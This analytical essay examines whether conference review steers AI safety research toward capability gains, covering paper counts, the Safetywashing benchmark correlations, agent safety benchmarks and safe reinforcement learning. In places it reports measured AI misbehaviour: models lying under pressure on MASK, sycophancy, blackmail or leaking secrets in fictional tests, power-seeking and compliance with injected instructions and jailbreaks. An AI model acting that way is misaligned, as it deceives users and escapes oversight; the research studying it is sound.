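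To check the labels, Silva and Oduro used a different developer's model to repeat the process on samples. The two sets of labels matched in 98% of cases for the first decision but only 85% for the second. One of the researchers then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96. The total of 2,182 is therefore less certain than the upward trend, which also appears in the papers from the first stage.

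In an earlier study that relied more on keywords, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 contained only safety terms. That is 2.8% of all the papers searched, compared with 3.1% for Silva and Oduro and 3.2% for the tracker over the same six years. The figures are close partly by chance, because Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety but lacked the 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS.

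In both 2026 counts, safety research's share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to about 4%. Reviewers were asking for better scores long before that, so their demands can't explain the timing, and they didn't keep safety research out. This growth is consistent with the steering claim, which concerns the kinds of safety research that succeed, not the amount.

### Common and rare topics

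The table groups the topics from the two 2026 counts. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and scheming means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.

| Topic | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 (% of safety papers) | AI Safety Research Tracker, 2019–2026 (% of safety papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 34.9 | 28.2 |
| Red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 25.2 | 25.1 |
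| Alignment training | 18.2 | 19.6 |
| Safeguards | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Agent foundations | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Other | 7.9 | 6.0 |

The row for control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk covers some of the dangers that most worry people who fear a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro count 28 papers in it: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous capabilities, 2 on control and 1 on biological risk. The tracker has 101 papers in the same row. Research on most of these subjects barely existed a few years before 2026, so much of the difference probably comes from that year, which supplied 43% of the tracker's safety papers and none of Silva and Oduro's.

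Both figures may also be too low. Each paper received only one topic, so a study that searches a model's internal workings for signs of deception might count as interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might well submit new tests for dangerous capabilities. The tracker's yearly totals are close to theirs for the same conferences, so it probably leaves those tracks out too.

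Work on control or dangerous capabilities rarely makes a model more capable, so its scarcity at the conferences is consistent with the claim that demand for performance gains steers safety research. But the count of company research up to mid-2024 included no control papers, even though companies can publish on their own websites without peer review. In the same count, 39% of the companies' safety papers were about improving training from human feedback, while alignment training and scalable oversight together make up only 23% to 27% of safety papers at the conferences. The categories don't match exactly, but there is no sign here that conferences favor commercially useful safety methods more than companies do.

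Companies are a poor comparison, however, because they have their own reasons to prefer methods that improve products. A fairer test would sort conference papers and unreviewed work by researchers with no product to sell into the same topics, then compare the two groups.

The results also depend on what counts as safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They started with 2,783 candidates from the databases and the references of influential papers, and kept 383 published before November 2023. The most common of their eight types of risk was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples. A classifier that handles those better is usually just more accurate. Silva and Oduro put most work of this kind in a separate class for reliability.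 If such work counts as safety research, a far larger share of safety research would improve capability, regardless of what reviewers wanted.

### Evidence measured on models

Silva and Oduro also recorded the kinds of evidence each abstract described. Automated metrics, which are scores computed without human judges, appeared in 93.8% of safety papers and 68.5% of ethics papers. About 38% of safety papers examined a model's internal workings, and 21% designed attacks. Only 1.1% of safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Evidence from systems in use appeared in 0.8% of safety papers.

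The 93.8% figure is probably normal for machine learning. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), 92% of the 56,800 papers at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 were empirical, and most empirical papers in the field report a computed score. Safety researchers seem to have adopted the norms of the conferences where they publish.

The contrast with ethics may partly reflect those habits, since about 34% of the ethics papers came from the three specialist ethics conferences, compared with 3% of the safety papers. If ethics papers at the general conferences used automated metrics as often as safety papers, the overall ethics figure of 68.5% would imply that about 20% of papers at the ethics conferences used them. That seems low, so the subject probably matters as well as the venue.

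Habits could also spread through collaboration, without any pressure from reviewers. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. A student who learns to write safety papers from other safety researchers may rely on metrics just because those researchers do.

These results support Lotfi and colleagues' premise that researchers prefer what they can score, but not the further inference from scores to capability, because an automated metric need not measure capability. The safety papers seem to lack evidence that is slow or expensive to collect. Silva and Oduro are concerned with racial harm, which researchers have often documented by studying affected people and deployed systems. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

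In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results. These were the three papers on red-teaming and the one on robustness, all of which are about attacks. None of the four papers on RLHF or the two on interpretability reported such results. The overall rate of 40% therefore depends on how many papers of each kind Navaie happened to include, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 69%. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way, but its planned measures, like the pilot's, do not include capability gains.

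### Interpretability as a test of the steering claim

Interpretability is the largest single topic in both 2026 counts. If reviewers insisted on performance gains, it should have stayed small, because a paper that explains how a model adds numbers, for example, seldom makes any model better at addition. In the tracker, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023. It has also grown at ACL and EMNLP, two of the main conferences on language processing. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of papers in their interpretability and analysis track rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than in any other track compared.

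Some interpretability researchers complain that reviewers ask for too little evidence that methods are useful. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, write that conferences accept papers that introduce a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss practical applications as "merely engineering". They think the rest of machine learning benefits from having to show gains on established benchmarks. This is their judgement of the field, and they do not compare accepted papers with rejected ones. They also report that at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

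The size of the topic is good evidence against a strong form of the steering claim, in which conferences leave little room for any safety research without a capability gain. A narrower form is still possible. Reviewers may accept an explanation as a contribution in itself but expect gains from a new way to train or run a model, because a new training method has obvious baselines to beat and an explanation of how a model works often has none. They would then expect gains from a paper on refusal training but not from a study of how refusal works inside the model.

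Labeling interpretability "safety" also makes it a weaker test than it looks. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper that gives general insight into how models reason counts as safety research even if it studies a toy model. Many of the researchers may just be curious. One respondent to a survey by Mosbach and colleagues wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Others hope to build better models, and they would have worked on interpretability even if nobody cared about safety.

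Orgad and colleagues want reviewers to give more weight to practical results. Their checklist covers whether an interpretability method beats standard approaches such as prompting and fine-tuning, and whether it leaves the model's other abilities intact. An improvement in safety would count as a practical result, so the gains they want need not be in capability. They have good reason to want the comparison, since prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a language model's behaviour better than interpretability-based methods on a benchmark called AxBench. If conferences adopted the checklist, researchers could compare interpretability research before and after, which would test the steering claim more directly than any count so far.

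### From explanations to faster models

Interpretability research can still contribute to capability when other researchers use its findings. The best-documented case began with Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. They help the model use information from earlier in a text. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, describes how this work inspired H3, a model design released in December 2022.

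Most language models rely on attention, a mechanism that compares every word with every earlier one, so the computing power needed grows with the square of the text's length. In H3, computing power grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the length. When a text grows from 2,000 words to 8,000, attention needs 16 times as much computing power and H3's method about 4.7 times as much. A design that needed this much less computing power for long texts without losing accuracy would be a clear capability gain.

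The discovery about induction heads helped because it suggested a test that needs little compute. In a task called associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "A 4, B 7, C 2" and must answer "7" when it next sees "B". A design that fails at this will probably struggle to use information from earlier in a real text. The designers of Hyena, a successor to H3, tested it on this and similar tasks in models with only one or two layers. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reports that designs with higher recall scores, especially on tasks with a larger set of symbols, also tended to predict ordinary text better, and suggests that such quick experiments might predict how well a design would work at scale. *Zoology* (2023), a later paper on recall in efficient language models, calls this use of interpretability "mechanistic design".

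Readers of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that no capability gain from interpretability had yet lasted as models grew larger or contributed to a leading model. Another replied that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment, and that more papers used it to improve capability. This reader wanted researchers to study models' values in particular, arguing that general knowledge of how models work is more likely to help the many people improving capability. They wrote soon after H3 and Hyena appeared, so their exchange can't settle whether later models benefited.

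Orgad and colleagues list further cases. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour, helped researchers find mislabelled examples and raise accuracy. In a 2025 study of robot learning, researchers used influence functions to discard demonstrations that hurt performance, and matched or beat the best earlier results with a third of the training data.

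Mosbach and colleagues tried to measure such influence more widely. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers and found 456 on other subjects that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability and analysis papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. Some of these improved how examples are given to a model in its prompt, which is a capability gain, but others reduced social bias. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 22 drew heavily on interpretability work. The study identified heavy influence with automatic labels, and it counted general analysis of what models can and cannot do as interpretability.

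Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in language processing, most of whom did not work on interpretability. Half gave improving models' capabilities as a reason interpretability matters, while 90% mentioned understanding what models can and cannot do. Most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but still possible.

Interpretability therefore has capability externalities, though they have probably been small so far. Reviewers' demands are unlikely to have caused them, because the original papers did not need to promise gains. They are also hard to prevent with the reporting that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. The researchers who discovered induction heads could have honestly reported that their work had no effect on capability, because the gains came later from someone else's design.

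### Papers that no count includes

The number of accepted papers on a topic depends on what researchers submit as well as on what reviewers choose. Silva and Oduro's two control papers could have come from about seven submissions at an acceptance rate of 30%, which would suggest that few people were writing such papers. They could also have come from forty submissions at a rate of 5%, which would suggest that reviewers were rejecting most of them. Researchers could use ICLR's public record of rejected submissions to find out which happened, but they still could not count the projects that nobody started.

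A great deal of safety research also appears outside the conferences. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude models to select and summarize those that were clearly about safety. The database includes many conference papers, so subtracting one total from the other would not give the amount of unreviewed work. The method also favors the subjects of the first 350 papers and misses most blog posts, which are important in this field.

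The database's creator thinks most of the papers have little substance and blames academic careers, which reward novel papers that other academics cite. This is the creator's impression rather than a measured result, and the incentive is different from the one in the steering claim. A researcher can publish novel, widely cited work without improving any score, as many interpretability researchers have done.

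Capability gains would be fairly easy to add to these counts. The tracker's data and instructions are public, and its language model already scores how central safety is to each paper. The model could also record whether an abstract reports a better result on a general task, since authors usually mention such results there. At present, the tracker would count both a paper on refusal training and a paper on a method that also raises mathematics scores as alignment training supported by automated metrics.

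## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability

If safety scores just measure capability, a reviewer who asks only for a better safety score may still be selecting more capable systems. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested dozens of openly available language models on safety and capability benchmarks to see whether the models that did well on one kind also did well on the other. The group included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had earlier asked safety researchers to report capability gains alongside safety gains.

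### From benchmark scores to a capability score

The method starts with a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. The main analysis covers 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Ren and colleagues rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, to put easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale.

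They then found the table's first principal component. This is the set of weights *w*, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. A model's weighted total is its capability score:

*c* = *Bw*

The combined score weights a benchmark more heavily if its results rise and fall with those on the other benchmarks. For the chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks.

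The last step compares two rankings of the models, one by capability score and one by a safety benchmark, with every safety score oriented so that higher means safer. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the rankings agree. For *n* models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, opposite rankings −100%, and unrelated rankings about 0.

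Here is an invented example with two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks.

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) | Capability score | Moral quiz (%) | Answers free of flattery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.58 | 55 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.37 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 0.29 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.50 | 75 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 2.15 | 85 | 50 |

Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 0.82 below in mathematics. Because there are only two benchmarks and they are positively correlated, both weights are 1/√2, so A's capability score is (−1.41 − 0.82)/√2, or −1.58. The moral quiz ranks the models in the same order as capability, except that A and B are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A reviewer therefore learns little from the quiz beyond what the capability score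 already shows. For resistance to flattery, the squared differences add up to 36 and the correlation is −80%, so resistance tends to fall as these models become more capable.

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They call anything below 40% low, but 26 models are too few to support a sharp boundary. Even if the models were a random sample, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 70%.

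### Scores that rise with capability and scores that fall

Around half the safety benchmarks turned out to be highly correlated with capability. The table shows results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is right or wrong in everyday situations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the true answer over a popular misconception | 81.2 |
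| MT-Bench | Giving answers in conversation that another language model rates highly | 78.7 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer to a rival model's | 62.1 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text-based adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user seems to want | −66.8 |

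Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge track capability while benchmarks of behaviour may not. A model needs to know what people consider wrong to do well on ETHICS, but it can know this and still flatter its users. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, and their results on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, show why. The correlation with capability is −37.3% when the text doesn't contain the answer and the model should say it can't tell. It is 76.8% when the text does contain the answer, which makes BBQ a test of reading comprehension. The BBQ paper presented this second version only as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

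GPQA's place in the table is debatable. Its creators hoped that researchers would use its questions to study scalable oversight, but such an experiment usually tests whether a less expert judge can reach the right answer with help, not whether the model can. The high correlation shows that the questions test capability, but not whether an oversight method does. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Ren and colleagues list GPQA among the capability benchmarks. The finding that "around half" of safety benchmarks track capability therefore depends partly on which benchmarks they counted as safety benchmarks.

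The MACHIAVELLI result is the least dependable. In the NeurIPS version, which covers 22 chat models, the correlations for power-seeking, harm and ethical violations are 46%, 48% and 55%, and Ren and colleagues conclude that power-seeking decreases as models grow. In the longer version, the source of the table's figures, they are −46%, −50% and −53%. The sizes are so close that one version probably has the sign reversed. The models' scores also differ very little on this benchmark, so it is poor evidence in either direction.

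### Two ways to score calibration

Researchers can score calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in several ways, and the choice of metric can decide whether it looks like a separate safety property. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of questions and always states confidence *p*. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared gap between its confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). It splits into two parts:

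(*a* − *p*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

Only the first part concerns calibration. The second shrinks as an already fairly accurate model becomes more accurate, whatever confidence it states.

A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A second model that is right 90% of the time but reports 99% confidence scores 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.10, which is much better because lower scores are better. Root-mean-square calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is 0 for the first model and nine percentage points for the second, which is overconfident.

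On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between chat models' accuracy and their Brier scores, reversed so that higher was better. For root-mean-square calibration error, the correlation with accuracy was 20.1%. This second correlation varied with the questions, reaching 47.9% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. That is above their limit for a low correlation. After they adjusted each model's confidence with a standard correction, it fell to −7.0%.

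A conference could reward calibration without rewarding accuracy by asking for a different metric. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to work on calibration instead of accuracy is practical only with the right metric.

### Attacks and dangerous knowledge

Tests of robustness to attack also differ in how closely their scores track capability. Scores on ANLI, a fixed collection of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models, track it closely. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading rewording to ordinary language tasks, and its scores had a 65.5% correlation with capability. The correlation for the ordinary tasks alone was 61.7%, so adding the attacks did not separate robustness from capability. Jailbreak scores did not follow this pattern, and image classifiers showed a similar split between fixed collections and attacks computed for each model.

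The table compares chat models with base models, which have had no training to act as assistants. Higher scores again mean safer models.

| Test | Base models (%) | Chat models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −79.2 | −31.4 |
| Jailbreaks that a language model writes and refines | −78.7 | −42.8 |
| Jailbreaks that add a computed string of characters | −61.5 | −28.4 |
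| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −19.6 | 40.4 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −92.5 | −87.5 |

More capable base models have worse safety scores, possibly because they follow harmful requests more competently. Training the models as assistants weakened this relationship for jailbreaks and reversed it for cyberattacks, where more capable models scored better.

The last row comes from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The safety score is the share of questions a model gets wrong. Ren and colleagues conclude that such tests are not prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't raise the score by making a model more capable. But the score is still strongly correlated with capability (−87.5%), and a developer could raise it by releasing a less capable model. A reviewer would therefore still need to check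 that a method had removed dangerous knowledge and left the rest.

### Differences between models and differences between methods

These correlations measure how scores vary across models, while most safety papers compare two methods on the same model. Suppose a new training method raises one model's TruthfulQA score from 50% to 55% and leaves its MMLU score at 70%. Greater general knowledge probably doesn't explain that gain, however strongly the two scores correlate across 26 models. Similarly, the 82.2% for ETHICS can't be used as the correlation between safety and capability gains in the conference model, because that correlation would have to come from comparing many methods.

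Ren and colleagues argue that norms for holding the model constant are weak. Early researchers on image corruption, for example, used metrics that controlled for a classifier's general ability, but later work shifted to metrics that did not. If a benchmark correlated with capability becomes popular, they expect developers to be under strong pressure to raise the score with a better model. They therefore prefer metrics that control for capability by design, such as root-mean-square calibration error.

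This reply is convincing for companies that announce new models, as the use of BBQ for Gemma shows. It is less convincing for peer review, because reviewers can insist on a comparison within one model. Studies of the safety tax already make such comparisons by reporting reasoning scores before and after safety training.

Readers raised other objections in the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong. One reader, shash42, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the correlation might reflect when the two kinds of progress happened to occur. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP would start to show a positive correlation. Someone could also deliberately get a low correlation by choosing which models to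 test.

In reply, adamk, one of the study's authors, agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection and may not hold for later models. He defended the correlations as a practical way to start finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow. He thought the method worked best among models that were trained similarly, or even belonged to a single family. Eight of the 26 chat models come from one family, Qwen1.5, ranging from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, but the main results pool all the families.

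Another reader, nostalgebraist, observed that correlation doesn't measure how much scores differ. If a set of models scored between 70.0% and 70.4% on a safety test, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but nobody could advertise the best model as much safer. adamk largely agreed, adding that a targeted safety method would stand out on such a test. So the correlations alone can't show which benchmarks are most open to misuse.

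A safety property can also matter a great deal even if it improves with capability, as we would expect if safe behaviour depends on understanding. Ren and colleagues accept this in the NeurIPS version. They call a strong correlation between a meaningful safety metric and capability a good outcome, because ordinary progress may then largely solve the problem, and they still want researchers to measure it. But they recommend that researchers spend their time on safety benchmarks with low correlations and look for methods that raise those correlations, so that later models become safer as they become more capable. They credit RLHF with having done this for toxic language.

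That recommendation supports a kind of safety work that a strict rule against capability externalities might discourage. It is also risky because a trend among past models may not continue. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but the trend later reversed. adamk and colleagues thought sycophancy would probably follow the same course.

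### Tests on newer models

Later studies tested newer models, mostly on different safety benchmarks, so they extend the 2024 analysis more than they repeat it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor and comes from many of the same researchers. It separates honesty from accuracy, which TruthfulQA mixes together. The researchers asked a model a factual question several times in neutral terms to establish what it believed. Then they gave it a reason to say something false, such as an instruction to write publicity for a client. They counted the model as inaccurate if its belief differed from the facts, and as lying if its statement differed from its belief.

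Across 27 models, accuracy correlated at 87.3% with the computing power used in training, while honesty correlated at −59.9%. The scoring may exaggerate the decline in honesty, because a model with no consistent belief about a question can't lie about it, and small models are less consistent. For example, a small and a large model might each lie on 40% of the questions they have a belief about. If the small one has beliefs about half the questions and the large one about 90%, they lie on 20% and 36% of all questions, so the small one appears more honest even though both lie equally often when they have a belief.

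Even so, the accuracy and honesty scores measure different things, and researchers can improve honesty directly. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, by 12.2%. A reviewer could credit that improvement without asking whether the model had learned any new facts.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models acting as agents use dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. Its safety score correlated only about 10% with the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The 2024 study had used the same leaderboard as a benchmark of alignment, whereas *PropensityBench* uses it as a measure of general capability.

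The most detailed later test is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its official metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. F1 had a 76% correlation with MMLU, compared with 16% for specificity, the share of harmless records that the model labels safe.

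As with calibration, the answer depends on the metric, and the official metric here, F1, has a further fault. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Two of the other benchmarks appear less related to capability. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent tests whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The scores that Wang and colleagues list for 18 models imply rank correlations with GPQA of about 12% for AgentHarm and 29% for InjecAgent.

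Wang and colleagues also show that correlations across a small group of models can easily mislead. Specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −64% across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models. Scores on a test of whether models resort to blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios had a correlation of −44% with capability across 21 models, but −16% after the group grew to 40.

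The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability was 8% among 21 models and 34% among 41. Both figures are higher than those for chat models in the 2024 study, which ranged from −28% to −43%. Higher figures would follow from shash42's objection if developers had since given their most capable models more training against jailbreaks. But the attacks and models differed from those in the 2024 study, and the rise from 8% to 34% could be due to chance.

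Models of similar capability from different companies often had different safety scores. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that which company developed a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in scores on the blackmail test and more than half on the jailbreak test. The comparison covers few models per company and doesn't identify a cause, but differences in how companies train their models are a likely one.

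Safety scores on AgentHarm and the jailbreak test also correlated well after the adjustment, at 72%. Both test whether a model complies with harmful requests, so willingness to comply seems to be something researchers can measure in more than one way and that general knowledge doesn't explain. But AgentHarm also partly measures capability, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. The model with the best AgentHarm score, Llama-3.1-8B, had one of the lowest GPQA scores in the group, so some of its apparent safety may come from being unable to do the tasks.

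## Safe reinforcement learning: methods judged on reward as well as violations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the result. Training changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward. Most training happens in simulators, because a real robot would have to collide with things to learn to avoid collisions. Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent such harm during and after training. Its papers usually report task performance and safety separately, so a reader can see whether a method is judged better for its performance or its safety.

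### Reward, cost and a limit

The usual approach gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for every step on which a robot touches something fragile. If *J*ᵣ(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and *J*꜀(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*꜀(π) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is a limit that a person chooses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defend the limit on the ground that a safety requirement usually has a point beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. An agent therefore gets no credit for bringing its cost below *d*, and reward decides between all the policies that comply. The demand for performance is part of the problem's definition before any reviewer sees a paper. There is a good reason for it, since a robot that never moves has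 no accidents and no use.

The winner depends on how researchers report results. The table shows three invented methods with a limit of 25.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Wins if researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 24 | The highest reward within the limit |
| B | 24 | 38 | The highest reward |
| C | 17 | 6 | The lowest cost |

Under the second strictest of the three rules, the best method is the one with the highest reward among those within the limit *d*. A beats C by one point of reward under this rule, although A causes four times as much harm. The result also depends on *d*, since the same rule would select C with a limit of 20 and B with a limit of 40.

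A's reward advantage over C is better described as a smaller alignment tax than as a capability gain, because an agent trained without any limit would usually earn more reward than either.

### What the early methods offered

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1 the robot ignored the zone, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

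Their own method, CPO, changes the policy in small steps. At each step it looks for the nearby policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. They proved that the expected cost after a step is at most

*d* + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ limits the size of the step, γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight, and ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from following the new policy. The guarantee can be very weak. With invented but ordinary values of γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so the guarantee excludes no possible total.

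CPO did much better in the experiments than the formula guarantees. It kept costs close to the limit throughout training, while a rival method often overshot or overcorrected. At ICML, Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO enforced the limit better "without compromising performance with respect to return" (reward).

Later papers on the same problem also claimed other gains. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports faster convergence and more stable training than standard methods. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) reports equal or better results on both reward and constraints. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) presents a simpler algorithm, FOCOPS, and reports "better performance" on simulated robots. Four papers are too few to establish a trend, but none presented its method as earning less reward than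 earlier constrained methods.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a separate program, called a shield, between the agent and its environment. A designer writes the safety rules in a formal language and supplies a rough model of how the environment behaves. An algorithm works out the states from which the agent can keep to the rules indefinitely, whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of them. The shield must therefore sometimes block actions that look harmless at the time, just as a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge.

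Shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones in small grid worlds, a driving simulation and a simulated water tank. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing performance. Faster learning is a capability gain, so the alignment tax was negative in three of the four settings.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the shield contained a model of the dangers that the unshielded agent had to discover. In the grid worlds, the shielded agent also learned from the rejected action and its replacement at once. Even so, some shielded versions settled on a route that was not the best. The gain in speed is believable where a designer can supply a suitable model, and Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for one the main drawback of their approach.

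Researchers have continued to develop shields, and some still advertise speed or efficiency in their papers' titles. Examples include *Safety through Permissibility* (2024), whose subtitle contains the phrase "Fast and Safe Reinforcement Learning", and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025).

### Safety Gym overturns a ranking

Until 2019, researchers tested safe-learning methods on different tasks and compared them in different ways. Ray and colleagues built a shared set of tests, which OpenAI released that November and described in *Safety Gym* (2019). A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases. The limit is 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, so a robot can do something unsafe 2.5% of the time. They ranked every agent that exceeded the limit below every agent that stayed within it.

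They compared CPO with a simpler technique, the Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training. In a basic version, each adjustment adds α(*J*꜀ − *d*) to λ, which can't fall below zero. Here *J*꜀ is the policy's cost and *d* is the limit, so λ keeps growing until the cost no longer exceeds the limit. If α is 0.1 and the limit is 25, a policy with a cost of 38 raises λ by 1.3, and one with a cost of 24 lowers it by 0.1.

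The table gives averages over the 18 environments with hazards, scaled so that PPO scores 1. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore safety constraints.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
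| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned more than twice the reward of either Lagrangian method but broke the limit in nearly every environment. A paper that reported only reward could have presented it as the best of the three. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so he helped publish evidence against his own method. The test wasn't conclusive, because Ray and colleagues tuned the methods by hand, trained each one three times per environment, and left out a learned predictor of danger that the original CPO used as a safety margin. The result still supports the argument that reviewers need scores to tell whether a safety method works.

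The results also show why researchers in this field care about reward. The Lagrangian version of PPO earned 76% less reward than PPO did without a limit. With a four-legged robot called Doggo, it stayed roughly within the limit but earned an average reward of 0.0.

### Harms that nobody listed

A designer who uses constraints has to specify the costs and could forget some. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constrained learning only moves the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that agents could learn costs from human data, and that a rule against hitting people stays useful when the task changes. Research on side effects focuses on the harms that the designer forgot to specify.

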